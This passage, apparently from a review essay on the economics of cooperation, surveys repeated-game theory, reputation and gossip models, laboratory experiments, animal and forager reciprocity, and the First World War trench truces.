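Defenders of the repeated-game view take these theorems to specify when repetition works in large groups. If members learn about each other only through a total, such as the market price, the pollution in a shared lake or the output of a team, C stays the same as the group grows, and members must be more patient in proportion to their number. If there is a separate signal about each member, as in eBay's ratings, C grows with the group and its size matters little. The same holds when people meet in pairs and each sees what the partner does, although each person then has only part of the information. Many of the arrangements Ostrom studied fit this account, since monitors watched individual users and penalties fell on the person who broke the rules.

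Sugaya and Wolitzky's largest example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a cartel of more than 7,000 producers who account for over 90 percent of Canadian output. Each producer would earn more by selling extra syrup while the others held back. The federation monitors its members' sales and can have a rule-breaker's sugar shack searched and his syrup impounded. He can also face fines, legal action and eventually the loss of his farm. Other producers keep their syrup and go on selling it. As far as Sugaya and Wolitzky can tell, producers are not worried that one person's cheating will start a price war.

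The cartel is good evidence that large groups need individual monitoring and targeted sanctions, but weaker evidence that repetition supplies them. The government authorises the federation, and neighbours who merely refused to deal with a cheat could not seize his farm. The theorems also take the signal as given, so they do not explain who would carry out the audits or pay for them. Advocates of the institutional view can therefore cite the same results as support. A growing group needs information about individuals, and much of what inspectors, courts and registries do is produce it.

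The theorems also assume that accidents are independent. If a single event, such as a drought, can make everyone fail at once, the impossibility result no longer becomes more severe as the group grows. The theorems further assume that members have settled on the same equilibrium. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found that people cooperated less in larger groups even when the lowest δ that could support cooperation stayed the same. They attribute this to greater uncertainty about what the others will do.

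## Whether reputation sustains cooperation among strangers

When people deal with each other in pairs, they can punish a cheat without punishing a whole group. But in a large population, a long time may pass before two partners meet again, and the threat of refusing help at the next meeting then loses its force. Bowles and Gintis work out how much. If a partner returns only every k rounds, a point earned at the next meeting is worth δᵏ now, so the condition for cooperation becomes

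δᵏb ≥ c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, the left side is 1.23 when k is 4 and 0.98 when k is 5, so two people can sustain cooperation by themselves if they meet every fourth round but not if they meet every fifth. If partners meet at random in a population of N, the same two people meet once every N − 1 rounds on average, and δ has to be at least (N − 1)/(N + 1) for them to sustain cooperation. In a population of 1,000, that threshold is 0.998.

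Cooperation between strangers therefore depends on third parties, because someone who cheats one person has to suffer for it when she meets others. Theorists have proposed that this could happen either because defection itself spreads from person to person or because news spreads about who defected.

### Defection as a contagion

Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know only what has happened to them. Suppose that 1,000 people pair off at random in every round and cannot recognise each other. Each person helps until she meets a defector, then defects against everyone. If Ana cheats somebody, she and her victim both defect in the next round, which makes four defectors, and then eight. After about ten rounds hardly anyone is cooperating. Ana earns 3 points a round instead of 2 while defection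 spreads, and nothing afterwards. With these payoffs, she does better to cooperate if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.89. In a population of a million, defection takes only about ten more rounds to spread, and the minimum δ rises to about 0.945.

The threat has a weakness that grim trigger between two people does not, because a very patient victim would rather keep cooperating for a while to slow the contagion. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this by making the punishment milder. In one version, everyone occasionally sees a random signal and returns to cooperating. In the example, if δ is 0.98, a fresh start in about one round in eleven leaves Ana almost indifferent between cheating and cooperating. If she cheats, her victim prefers to defect, because there is less cooperation left to protect once a contagion is under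 way.

The method works less well in other games. Wolitzky describes a market in which sellers choose the quality of their goods and buyers choose whether to buy. A buyer who meets a dishonest seller in the first round knows that nearly all the other sellers are still honest, so he keeps buying and the contagion never starts. Deb and González-Díaz solved this problem by having everyone ignore cheating during a long opening phase. A buyer who meets a cheat can then believe that the cheating began long ago and that many others are about to stop cooperating too.

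Ellison also proved that his strategies survive small amounts of error and remain nearly efficient. Wolitzky points out that this result applies to a population of fixed size as errors become very rare. If 1,000 people each make an error once in a hundred moves, about ten new contagions start in every round.

### Image scoring and standing

Contagious punishment falls on everybody because nobody knows who is to blame. Kandori also showed that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates it systematically. Biologists call the corresponding behaviour indirect reciprocity, which means helping people according to how they have treated others.

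The rules differ in how they treat a justified refusal. Suppose Carl has cheated somebody, Ana refuses to help him, and Ben meets Ana next. Under image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund proposed in 1998, Ben looks only at whether Ana helped her last partner, so he refuses to help her. The next person then refuses to help Ben, and so Carl's cheating starts a chain of refusals. Under the standing rule, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, a person loses her good standing only by refusing to help someone whose own standing is good. Ana therefore keeps her good standing, and Ben helps her.

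Image scoring also gives Ana a reason not to punish Carl. Refusing to help him saves her 1 point, but she then loses Ben's help in the next round, which is worth 0.8 × 3, or 2.4 points. She does better to help Carl despite what he did, and if everyone reasons this way, cheating has no consequences. Under the standing rule, she loses nothing by refusing Carl.

Wolitzky explains the general difficulty with records that list only a person's own actions. The future reward for helping must be at least 1 point, or people will not help partners with good records, and at most 1 point, or they will help partners with bad records too. In the donation game it must therefore be exactly 1 point. Image scorers can achieve this by helping people with bad scores about 58 percent of the time, which is also the highest safe forgiveness rate for generous tit-for-tat. Everyone is then indifferent between helping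 and refusing, so full cooperation is an equilibrium, but selection does not stop other strategies from drifting in.

A record that also shows what each past partner did removes the difficulty. So does letting people punish cheats by refusing to deal with them. Nobody is tempted to refuse an honest partner, so observers need not ask whether a refusal was justified. This helps explain why online ratings can work even though they give little context.

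Standing can even support contributions to a group project. Panchanathan and Boyd followed such a project with a series of helping games, in which anyone who had not contributed started in bad standing. In their example, a selfish member who makes no mistakes would give up as much as 10 points for the project to protect her future in the helping games. Bowles and Gintis object that everyone would have to know each person's standing, whom that person has met and what happened at each meeting, although few people witness most dealings.

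### Committed defectors

Both proposals assume that everyone responds to incentives. Ellison had warned that a single player who always defected would ruin contagion. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved that if each player has a small, independent chance of being someone who always defects, no strategies can sustain cooperation in a large population under anonymous matching.

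Their argument compares a committed defector with Ana, a selfish player who could imitate one. If Ana always defects, the others see exactly what they would see if she behaved normally and the population contained one more committed defector. Nobody knows how many committed defectors there are, and 51 is about as likely as 50, so the others' behaviour hardly changes on average. In equilibrium Ana cannot gain by imitating a committed defector, so committed defectors cannot earn much more than she does. But when nobody can recognise anybody, strangers help defectors and cooperators equally often, and defectors keep the 1 point that a cooperator gives up each time she helps. Ana's earnings can therefore stay close to theirs only if she rarely helps.

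If each player has a 5 percent chance of being a committed defector, the formula limits selfish players in the example game to helping in at most 29 percent of rounds in a population of 1,000, and about 1 percent in a population of a million. Neither patience nor perfect information about how many people defected in each round raises the limit. The result depends on uncertainty about the number of committed defectors. If everyone knew that number was even, a single additional defection would be detectable because it would make the total odd. The formula also sets no limit on helping in the example game when there are fewer than about four committed defectors on average.

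People can usually recognise those they deal with, so anonymity is a strong assumption. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, dropped it and found that cooperation in a large population depends on whether the others can hold a defector's payoff below the population average. Players of the donation game can do this by refusing to help him while still helping each other. This is impossible in a public goods game where people can reward contributors only with voluntary gifts of money, because someone who neither contributes nor gives money away still benefits from everyone else's contributions and always does better than average. Fines solve the problem because they can push his payoff below the average.

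Being able to punish a particular person does not sustain cooperation if nobody finds out whom to punish. In *Communication and Community Enforcement* (2021), Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that players recognise their partners but meet each one only rarely. Each player learns only whether her current partner helped, so she again has too little information about too many people. Cooperation collapses if keeping track of everybody takes much longer than the players look ahead. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, players hardly care about events more than a few hundred rounds away, but in a population of 100,000 they meet a given partner only about once every 100,000 rounds.

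### When opinions differ

Even people who do hear about others may disagree about them. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) compares four rules for judging a person who has helped or refused someone. Under all four, helping someone with a good reputation counts as good and refusing them counts as bad. The rules differ on how to judge a person who helps or refuses someone with a bad reputation.

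| Rule | Judgement after helping someone bad | Judgement after refusing someone bad |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

If everyone agrees on who has a good reputation, simple standing and stern judging can both sustain cooperation. Under either norm, with a 2 percent chance of misjudging each act, 98 percent of people have a good reputation at any time. Shunning does much worse, because anyone who meets a partner with a bad reputation gets one too, whatever she does.

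Murase and Hilbe then consider the opposite extreme, in which a single random observer sees each act and people's opinions are independent. They prove that no cooperative rule is then evolutionarily stable. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to help Carl while Ben watches. Only Ben's opinion of Carl matters for her reputation, but she can't infer it from her own. She therefore gains nothing by treating people she considers good and bad differently, and does best either to help everyone or to help nobody.

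Ana's best choice depends on the rule people use to judge each other. Under stern judging, reputations become as random as coin tosses. Observers approve of her half the time whether she helps everyone or nobody, so she should defect. Under simple standing with a 2 percent error rate, people think well of seven eighths of the others, and helping raises Ana's chance of a good reputation by 84 percentage points. That increase is worth 2.5 points in the example game, so she should help everyone. Unconditional cooperators can then spread, and defectors can exploit them, as happens in populations of tit-for-tat players.

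Even when everyone watches every act, occasional private errors can remove the incentive to refuse help to people with bad reputations. Suppose Ana thinks badly of Carl under simple standing. She is as likely to have made a mistake as he is to have lost his good name generally, so on average about half the population thinks well of him. If she refuses him, she loses about half of b in help from others and saves c, so refusing is worthwhile only if b is less than about twice c. With b = 3 and c = 1, she should help him anyway.

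Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas*, they prove that full cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium even if people disagree about each other and make mistakes. In the strategies they study, players forgive just often enough that a single deviator earns the same whatever he does, like the image scorers who help 58 percent of people with bad scores. The two results are compatible because a Nash equilibrium need not be evolutionarily stable, and Murase and Hilbe note that any other strategy can drift into such a population. They also leave open whether a mixture of several strategies could sustain cooperation with independent opinions.

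### Gossip

Gossip can bring people's opinions into line. Murase and Hilbe analyse a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues in which people repeatedly adopt a randomly chosen person's opinion of a third party. In the example game with 2 percent errors, stern judging is stable only if at least 67 percent of others share a person's good opinion of someone else. A little gossip is enough to reach this level, but people then help in only 60 percent of games, compared with 94 percent when there is five times as much gossip. Murase and Hilbe expect opinions to become harder to align as groups grow, which may limit the size of groups that can rely on reputation.

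Gossip also solves the problem of committed defectors. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2021 model, each player keeps a blacklist of people she believes have cheated, compares it with her partner's before each game, and refuses to help anyone on it. The number of people who know about a cheat roughly doubles each round, so the news reaches 1,000 people in about ten rounds and a million in about twenty. That is as fast as contagion, but because players learn who cheated, the others can go on helping each other. This scheme is only approximately an equilibrium because it breaks down if a large share of the population are committed defectors. An exact equilibrium requires more complicated strategies, in which players cooperate only after learning that enough of the others are not committed defectors.

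Blacklists are useful only if people tell the truth. Bowles and Gintis doubt that selfish people would, since they may gain from a false report and do not care whom it harms. A victim of cheating may also gain by staying silent. Suppose Ana trades with Ben and Carl, each relationship is worth 5 points to her, and she would lose both if she cheated either man. Ben can then safely trust her with nearly 10 points. If Carl cheats her and everyone shuns him for good, she has only her relationship with Ben left to lose. If she tells Ben, he will trust her with less than 5 points. If she keeps quiet, he will still hand over nearly 10, and she can keep them and lose only 5.

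Wolitzky reports that ostracism can encourage honest reports if it is temporary. If a cheater will eventually be back in business, the person who reports him still has future trade with him to protect. *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller 2021) finds that when both sides of a trade are tempted to cheat, people report honestly only if the volume of trade is low. When only one side is tempted, the need for honesty does not limit trade. Ali and Miller therefore recommend that one side move first or have its performance guaranteed from outside. If a buyer pays in advance, for example, she cannot cheat the next seller and so has no reason to hide what the last one did.

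Sugaya and Wolitzky's more complicated strategies also make honesty worthwhile, provided that people are patient enough for news to spread through the population in time. Villagers or traders are unlikely to follow anything so elaborate. More simply, victims may dislike cheats and enjoy telling others about them. Since talking takes so little effort, even a slight dislike would be enough to make most victims speak up. But it would not stop a malicious person from inventing an offence, so a community that relies on gossip still needs some way to check it.

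## How people and animals behave when they meet repeatedly

In most experiments on repeated games, two people play a prisoner's dilemma with each other for an unknown number of rounds, and the experimenter sets δ and the payoffs. This is a simpler case than a community of strangers.

### Repeated games without a known end

In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan reproduced open-ended relationships in the laboratory by using a random draw after each round to decide whether the game continued. Players knew the odds, so the chance of another round served as δ. Their subjects cooperated in the first round 19 percent of the time when δ was 0.105 and 36 percent of the time when it was 0.895. The rise is small, given that no equilibrium allows cooperation at the lower value and cooperation is easy to sustain at the higher one.

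Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, attribute the weak result to the subjects' inexperience. Roth and Murnighan's subjects played only one repeated game under each condition, against a pre-programmed opponent. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 later papers, in which 2,415 subjects faced 32 combinations of δ and payoffs. These subjects usually played the repeated game at least seven times, changing partners after each game. Dal Bó and Fréchette used their choices to estimate what Roth and Murnighan would have found with experienced players. After rescaling, Roth and Murnighan's payoffs match the donation game used so far, with b = 3 and c = 1, so the estimates apply to it too.

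| Share cooperating in the first round (estimated) | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a subject's first game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| In the seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| In the fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

People new to the game barely respond to δ. With practice, they mostly cooperate when they have a lot to gain from it and mostly stop when they have nothing to gain.

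The theory also predicts that cooperation will disappear when it is not an equilibrium, and this is roughly what happens. By the seventh game, only 14 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round when cooperation was not an equilibrium, compared with 49 percent when it was. About half the subjects therefore did not cooperate in the first round even when cooperation was an equilibrium, although economists who study price-fixing have often assumed that firms will settle on the best equilibrium available to them.

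Subjects cooperated at very different rates in games where cooperation was an equilibrium. In one game with δ = 0.875, 86 percent cooperated in the first round, while about a third did in two others with the same δ. In a game with δ = 0.75, a player who cooperated alone lost eight times as much as he would have gained from mutual cooperation, and hardly anyone cooperated. Cooperation was still an equilibrium in that game, because whether it is one depends on the gain from cheating but not on the loss from being cheated.

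### The risk of cooperating first

The loss matters to a player who is unsure what her partner will do. Suppose she expects him either to use grim trigger or always to defect. In the donation game at δ = 0.8, grim trigger gives her the higher expected payoff if the chance that he uses it is above one in eight. Tit-for-tat needs the same share of the population to spread, because the two calculations compare the same payoffs.

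Game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant if the required chance that the partner will cooperate is below one half. That chance was about 5 percent in the experiment where 86 percent cooperated, and 80 percent in the one with the very large loss. The table gives the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round.

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
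| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

When cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, experienced subjects cooperate about as rarely as they do in one-shot games. When it is risk-dominant, they cooperate more if cooperation is worthwhile even at a lower chance that their partner will cooperate. But a majority still defected in some of these games, and Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where conditions strongly favoured it.

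Anonymous subjects who share no custom tend to cooperate when cooperating is a safe bet, which partly answers Bowles and Gintis's complaint that the folk theorem does not predict which equilibrium a group will reach. However, the calculation of whether cooperating is safe considers only two of the infinitely many possible strategies, and its success in predicting behaviour does not show that anyone reasons this way.

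Subjects seem to form expectations from the people they meet. If a partner opened by cooperating, a subject was 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game by cooperating, usually with a different partner. Playing a game of 15 rounds instead of five raised that likelihood by about 6 points, although chance determined a game's length. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that when beliefs start close to the dividing line, such chance differences could lead otherwise similar groups to very different habits.

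### The strategies people use

A cooperation rate does not show how people respond to defection. Two players who cooperate in every round could both be using tit-for-tat, grim trigger or unconditional cooperation. Experimenters therefore either estimate which mixture of strategies best fits the choices made across many games or ask subjects to submit a complete plan. Dal Bó and Fréchette asked subjects for plans in a game where cooperation becomes an equilibrium at δ = 0.72 and risk-dominant at about 0.82.

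| δ | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Suspicious tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 5% | 6% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 47% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 39% | 17% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 25% | 6% | 0% |

Most of the change comes between δ = 0.75 and δ = 0.9, where cooperation becomes risk-dominant. The last row is less reliable because only 36 people played at that δ and about half of them chose other plans.

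Researchers have estimated or collected people's strategies under 17 sets of conditions. In 15 of these, constant defection, tit-for-tat and grim trigger together account for a majority of strategies. Unconditional cooperation is usually rare. People therefore withhold help from those who defect, as the repeated-game view requires. But many use tit-for-tat, whose threat to retaliate is not credible in the strict sense.

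Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) conclude in *Direct reciprocity among humans* that theory is good at predicting when people cooperate but much worse at predicting which strategies they use. Longer games and larger gains from cooperation both raise cooperation, as the models imply. But subjects rarely use win-stay, lose-shift, which did so well in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, even in conditions that should strongly favour it.

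Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that the problem may lie in the simulations. Many of them assume that new strategies are very rare, so nearly everyone plays the same way, which favors win-stay, lose-shift. Human subjects vary a great deal, and tit-for-tat is useful in a mixed population because it is hard to exploit. Win-stay, lose-shift may also confuse people, because after a mistake it goes back to cooperating only once both players have defected.

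Mistakes make people more forgiving. In an experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, the computer reversed some choices at random, so players could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Many said they gave the partner the benefit of the doubt at first and retaliated only after several defections. Theorists had correctly predicted that errors would favour lenient strategies. However, Rossetti and Hilbe report that cooperation falls even when error rates are quite small.

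### Calculation or kindness

The same experiments offer some evidence on why people cooperate. Dreber and her colleagues also had their subjects divide money with someone who had no say in the split. The generous subjects were more cooperative than the others only when cooperation was not an equilibrium of the repeated game. Most subjects said their motive was to earn the most points in the long run.

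Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let subjects choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. Subjects defected more often in the last round, and few of them returned a partner's cooperation in that round. This is hard to reconcile with one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, where about half of second movers return cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette consider it an open question why repetition seems to make concern for others less important.

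In experiments with repeated games, cooperation did not vary consistently with gender, patience, attitude to risk or training in economics. In one study, groups with high and lower scores on an intelligence test behaved alike in their first game, but when δ was high, only the high-scoring groups learned to cooperate. Apart from the game itself, the best predictor of a person's later choices was their first move. People who cooperated in the first move of their first game were about 29 percentage points more likely to cooperate in later games.

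### Games with a known end

If everyone knows which round will be the last, backward induction predicts defection throughout. Experimenters had disagreed about whether people learn to play this way. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found that defection began earlier as subjects gained experience, but James Andreoni and John Miller found that it began later. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one. Their subjects played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation easier or harder.

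In experiments where the game lasts a known number of rounds, subjects gradually learn threshold strategies. A player with a threshold of six cooperates before round six as long as the partner does, and defects from round six on. Beginners switch between cooperation and defection. As they settle on thresholds, they stop defecting early in the game, so cooperation in the opening rounds rises. But a player who expects her partner to defect from round six does best to defect from round five, so the thresholds slowly move to earlier rounds. Whether an experimenter saw cooperation rise or fall depended on which process was faster and when the experiment stopped.

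In the eight-round game with easy payoffs, the share who cooperated in the first round rose to nearly 90 percent and was still at that level after 30 games, while cooperation in the last rounds was disappearing. Embrey and colleagues then estimated how each subject learned and simulated much longer play. In the simulations, cooperation kept falling, but so slowly that a fair amount could remain even after many games. Rossetti and Hilbe report a similar pattern in ten-round games that people played online over 20 days. At the end of the experiment, cooperation was still high until round eight.

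Threshold strategies may also explain why Russell Cooper and his colleagues saw a steady decline in cooperation instead of the sudden collapse that the Kreps model implies. If each player stops cooperating abruptly but different players stop in different rounds, the average rate of cooperation will decline steadily.

Many researchers have thought that people cooperate more in longer games because they cannot reason backwards through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this by choosing payoffs so that cooperating was as risky in an eight-round game with difficult payoffs as in a four-round game with easy ones. First-round cooperation was about the same in both, mostly between 40 and 60 percent, even though the longer game required twice as many steps of backward reasoning. A longer game makes cooperation more valuable without raising the loss from trusting the wrong partner, because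 a player using grim trigger, who stops cooperating for good after one defection, can be cheated only once. In a ten-round donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, grim trigger does better than constant defection if the chance that the partner is also using it is above one in eighteen.

Knowing when the game will end still makes a difference. Dal Bó found more cooperation in games that ended at random than in games with a known end and the same expected length. In a public goods experiment, contributions were no higher under a random end, but they fell less between the first round and the last.

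### Groups and strangers

Martínez-Martínez and Normann had 142 people play in groups of two to nine, in games that lasted 60 seconds on average and let players change their move at any instant. The payoffs from full cooperation, full defection and being the only defector were the same in every group size, and so was the lowest δ that could sustain cooperation. Players cooperated 57 percent of the time in pairs and 13 percent of the time in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more as the session went on, but larger groups did not, and their members almost never all cooperated at once.

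Other participants, who could choose any degree of cooperation with a slider, cooperated much less. Efferson and colleagues' simulated players also found cooperation harder to sustain when they could choose how much to help, though the cause may differ.

Group size affects cooperation largely because cooperating is riskier in larger groups. If a group keeps cooperating only when everyone does, each member relies on all the others, so she has to be more confident in each of them when the group is larger. Similarly, reciprocators need a larger share of the population to spread when groups are larger.

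Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, tested this reasoning by changing group size together with the price of cooperating. Each member earned $20 a round if all cooperated and $11 if all defected. Cooperating instead of defecting lowered a member's payoff by either $9 or $1, and δ was 0.75. The last two columns give cooperation rates after subjects had played 15 games.

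| Group size | Price of cooperating | Chance needed for each companion | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 35.7% | 18.5% |

The measure of risk predicts cooperation well in the later rounds. Cooperating was equally risky in pairs with a high price and in groups of four with a low price, and people cooperated about equally often in both. The measure predicts first moves less well, since many people were willing to try cooperating when it cost only $1, even in groups where cooperation was bound to fail.

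When a group changed size halfway through a session, people adjusted their expectations to the new risk. When groups of four became pairs, first-round cooperation immediately rose from 18 to 60 percent. When pairs became groups of four, it stayed high for a while and then fell to 17 percent. Communication had a much larger effect. In a game where hardly anyone had cooperated, Boczoń and colleagues let groups exchange messages before play, and 95 percent cooperated in the first round and 80 percent afterwards. The messages were not binding, so they can only have worked by changing what people expected of each other. The effect vanished when δ was so low that cooperation was barely an equilibrium.

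People also cooperate more if they can leave their partners. Rossetti and Hilbe review experiments in which subjects play with several neighbours in a network and must choose the same move towards all of them. Cooperation usually decays in these experiments, whatever the shape of the network. When subjects could cut their ties to defectors, cooperation rose considerably, even if cutting a tie was expensive. This supports Binmore's argument that villagers maintain cooperation by shunning individuals.

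Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari studied cooperation among strangers in 2009. Subjects in groups of four met a random, anonymous member of their group each round, with a 95 percent chance of another round. Full cooperation was possible in equilibrium, because subjects could fear that one defection would spread through the group. Subjects cooperated fairly often, and some ways of monitoring and punishing raised cooperation, but most preferred to punish selectively rather than defect against the whole group.

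In 2013 Camera, Casari and Maria Bigoni extended the test to groups of up to 32, whose members were repeatedly paired with strangers and took turns being able to help. Cooperation fell as groups grew, although the payoffs and the information stayed the same. When the experimenters handed out worthless tokens, subjects began to give a token in return for help and to refuse help without one, and cooperation no longer fell with group size. Tokens can replace reputations, and they don't require anyone to remember or report past behavior. In theory, the threat of contagion could have sustained full cooperation in every group without tokens.

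### Whether animals reciprocate

Trivers had applied his theory to birds and fish, and biologists soon looked for tit-for-tat in nature. The most famous early claim concerned sticklebacks, small fish that sometimes swim up to a predator in pairs to inspect it. In 1987 Manfred Milinski placed single sticklebacks near a predator in a tank with a mirror. In one mirror the fish's reflection looked like a companion keeping pace with it, and in a tilted mirror the companion seemed to fall behind. The fish swam closer to the predator when the companion kept pace, as a tit-for-tat player would. But critics pointed out that a fish that merely likes to stay near others would do the same, and that nobody had shown the payoffs to be those of a prisoner's dilemma.

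Vampire bats provide stronger evidence. A bat that fails to feed for two or three nights can starve, and its roost-mates sometimes regurgitate blood for it. Gerald Wilkinson reported in 1984 that sharing among wild bats in Costa Rica depended on both kinship and how regularly two bats roosted together. Gerald Carter and Wilkinson later fasted 20 captive bats one at a time over two years and recorded who fed them. The amount of food a bat had received from another was 8.5 times better than kinship at predicting how much it gave that bat. Most sharing pairs were unrelated, and donors started the exchange more often than recipients, so pestering by hungry bats does not fully explain the sharing.

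Tim Clutton-Brock argued in a 2009 review that firm evidence of reciprocity in animal societies was rare. He thought many apparent examples were either acts that benefit both animals immediately or cases in which one animal manipulates another.

Carter argued in 2014 that reciprocity seemed rare mainly because biologists had narrowed its definition. Trivers's original definition required only that help depend on help received. Later researchers looked for something like tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with quick, exact responses to a single partner, and sometimes assumed that this took sophisticated reasoning. Using Trivers's definition, Carter found reciprocity in fish, birds, rats and primates, and even in exchanges between plants and fungi.

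Much of this dispute is about how to define reciprocity, but the narrower definition matters for the models. The finding that bats feed those who have fed them supports Trivers without showing that any animal follows the strategies theorists study. In 2002 David Stephens and two colleagues tested the theory more directly by having captive blue jays play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for food. The jays kept cooperating only if their partner reciprocated and the experimenters made the birds discount later food less. Animals generally discount delayed food steeply, so a low δ may be one reason reciprocity is hard to find.

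Reciprocity over long periods is also easy to miss. In 2025 Alexis Earl, Carter, Dustin Rubenstein and their colleagues published a study in *Nature* of two decades of records on superb starlings in Kenya. These starlings help to feed other birds' chicks, and they prefer to help relatives. But they often helped unrelated birds even when relatives were available, and some pairs swapped roles over the years, each helping when the other was breeding, though over a season or two the help would have looked one-sided.

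### Food sharing among foragers

Hunters have good and bad days, and a large animal provides more meat than one family can eat before it spoils. Meat is therefore worth more to a hungry neighbour than to the hunter, so sharing it has the structure of a donation game. Neighbours usually meet again the next day, so the game is repeated.

In a 2004 review, the anthropologist Michael Gurven compared four explanations of why foragers share food. They may be feeding relatives, expecting food in return, advertising their skill, or giving in to demands that are not worth resisting. He concluded that each explains part of the pattern. Sharing is often unbalanced. Good hunters can give away much more than they get back, and families with many children tend to receive more than they give.

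People who share food may be repaid in another form. Among the Ache of Paraguay, Gurven and his colleagues found that people who had produced more food and given more of it away received food from more people when they were sick or injured. This is a kind of reciprocity, but counting the meals exchanged in an ordinary month would not reveal it.

In 2013, Adrian Jaeggi and Michael Gurven combined 32 studies of humans and other primates. They found a correlation of 0.20 to 0.48 between giving and receiving food, depending on how strictly they controlled for other explanations. This accounts for 4 to 23 percent of the variation in sharing. Kinship and pressure from others had effects of similar strength, and reciprocity mattered about as much among other primates as among people. These results support the repeated-game view as one of several explanations of food sharing.

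Some peoples explicitly reject keeping accounts of who owes whom. Maasai herders in East Africa have partners they may ask for livestock when in need. The partner should give if he can, and the gift creates no debt. A player who followed tit-for-tat would stop giving to a partner who was too poor to reciprocate, even though that partner would need help most. Athena Aktipis, Lee Cronk and their colleagues simulated herds struck at random by drought and disease, and the herds survived longer under the Maasai rule than when every gift had to be repaid.

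## What a game model explains about a real society

Simulated herds survive longer under the Maasai rule of giving to partners in need, so the rule could have lasted because it protects the people who follow it. Showing that it did last for that reason requires evidence from Maasai history. Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which show that certain causes could produce an outcome, from how-actually explanations, which must also show that those causes were at work and that the outcome would have been different without them.

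Theorems and simulations about repeated games mostly explain how cooperation is possible. A single possible case is enough to refute the claim that selfish people can never cooperate without a sovereign. But a historian who wants to know why one village shares its harvest needs an explanation of what actually led to the sharing. Axelrod attempted this kind of explanation for the informal truces of the First World War, and other scholars can check his account against the many letters and diaries that soldiers left.

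### Truces in the trenches

According to Pan Macmillan's summary of *Trench Warfare 1914-18*, a history by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, soldiers spent 90 percent of their time in combat on small engagements, in which they often had some choice about how hard to fight. Ashworth found that opposing units often reached tacit understandings, known as "live and let live", such as holding their fire at mealtimes or leaving certain places alone.

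*The Live-and-Let-Live System in Trench Warfare in World War I*, a chapter of Axelrod's 1984 book, treats these truces as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The players are two opposing battalions of about a thousand men each, which can shoot to kill or deliberately miss. Axelrod argued that weakening the enemy would help a battalion survive if a major battle came, so shooting to kill was better in the short run whatever the other side did. But both battalions preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing. Since the lines hardly moved, the same units faced each other for long periods, which made reciprocity possible.

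Much of Ashworth's evidence fits this reading. Some truces began because both sides fetched their rations at the same hour, and others because bad weather stopped the fighting. German snipers showed the British how accurately they could shoot by firing at a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. Units that broke an understanding could expect retaliation. Battalions changed places with others behind the line about every eight days, but the departing soldiers explained the local arrangements to their replacements.

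Raids are Axelrod's best evidence in his account of the informal truces between enemy units in the trenches of the First World War. Headquarters wanted constant aggression but could not easily tell who was shooting to kill. One unit kept a coil of enemy wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no man's land. Then commanders began ordering raids on enemy trenches by ten to two hundred men. Nobody could fake a raid, because a successful one produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties. Each raid provoked another, and the truces collapsed. The British high command had introduced raids to show the French that it was doing its part, not to end the truces. The episode therefore resembles an experiment in which an outsider removes one condition for cooperation.

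### Whether the soldiers wanted to shoot

*Methodology as ideology* (2008), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, argues that soldiers on the Western Front were not generally in a prisoner's dilemma, because firing a rifle exposed the soldier who fired it, so holding fire reduced his immediate risk. In a later post for Good Authority, a political science website, Gelman adds that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get soldiers to shoot, and credits the political scientist Joanne Gowa with making the same point in 1986. *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concludes that the fighting is what needs explaining.

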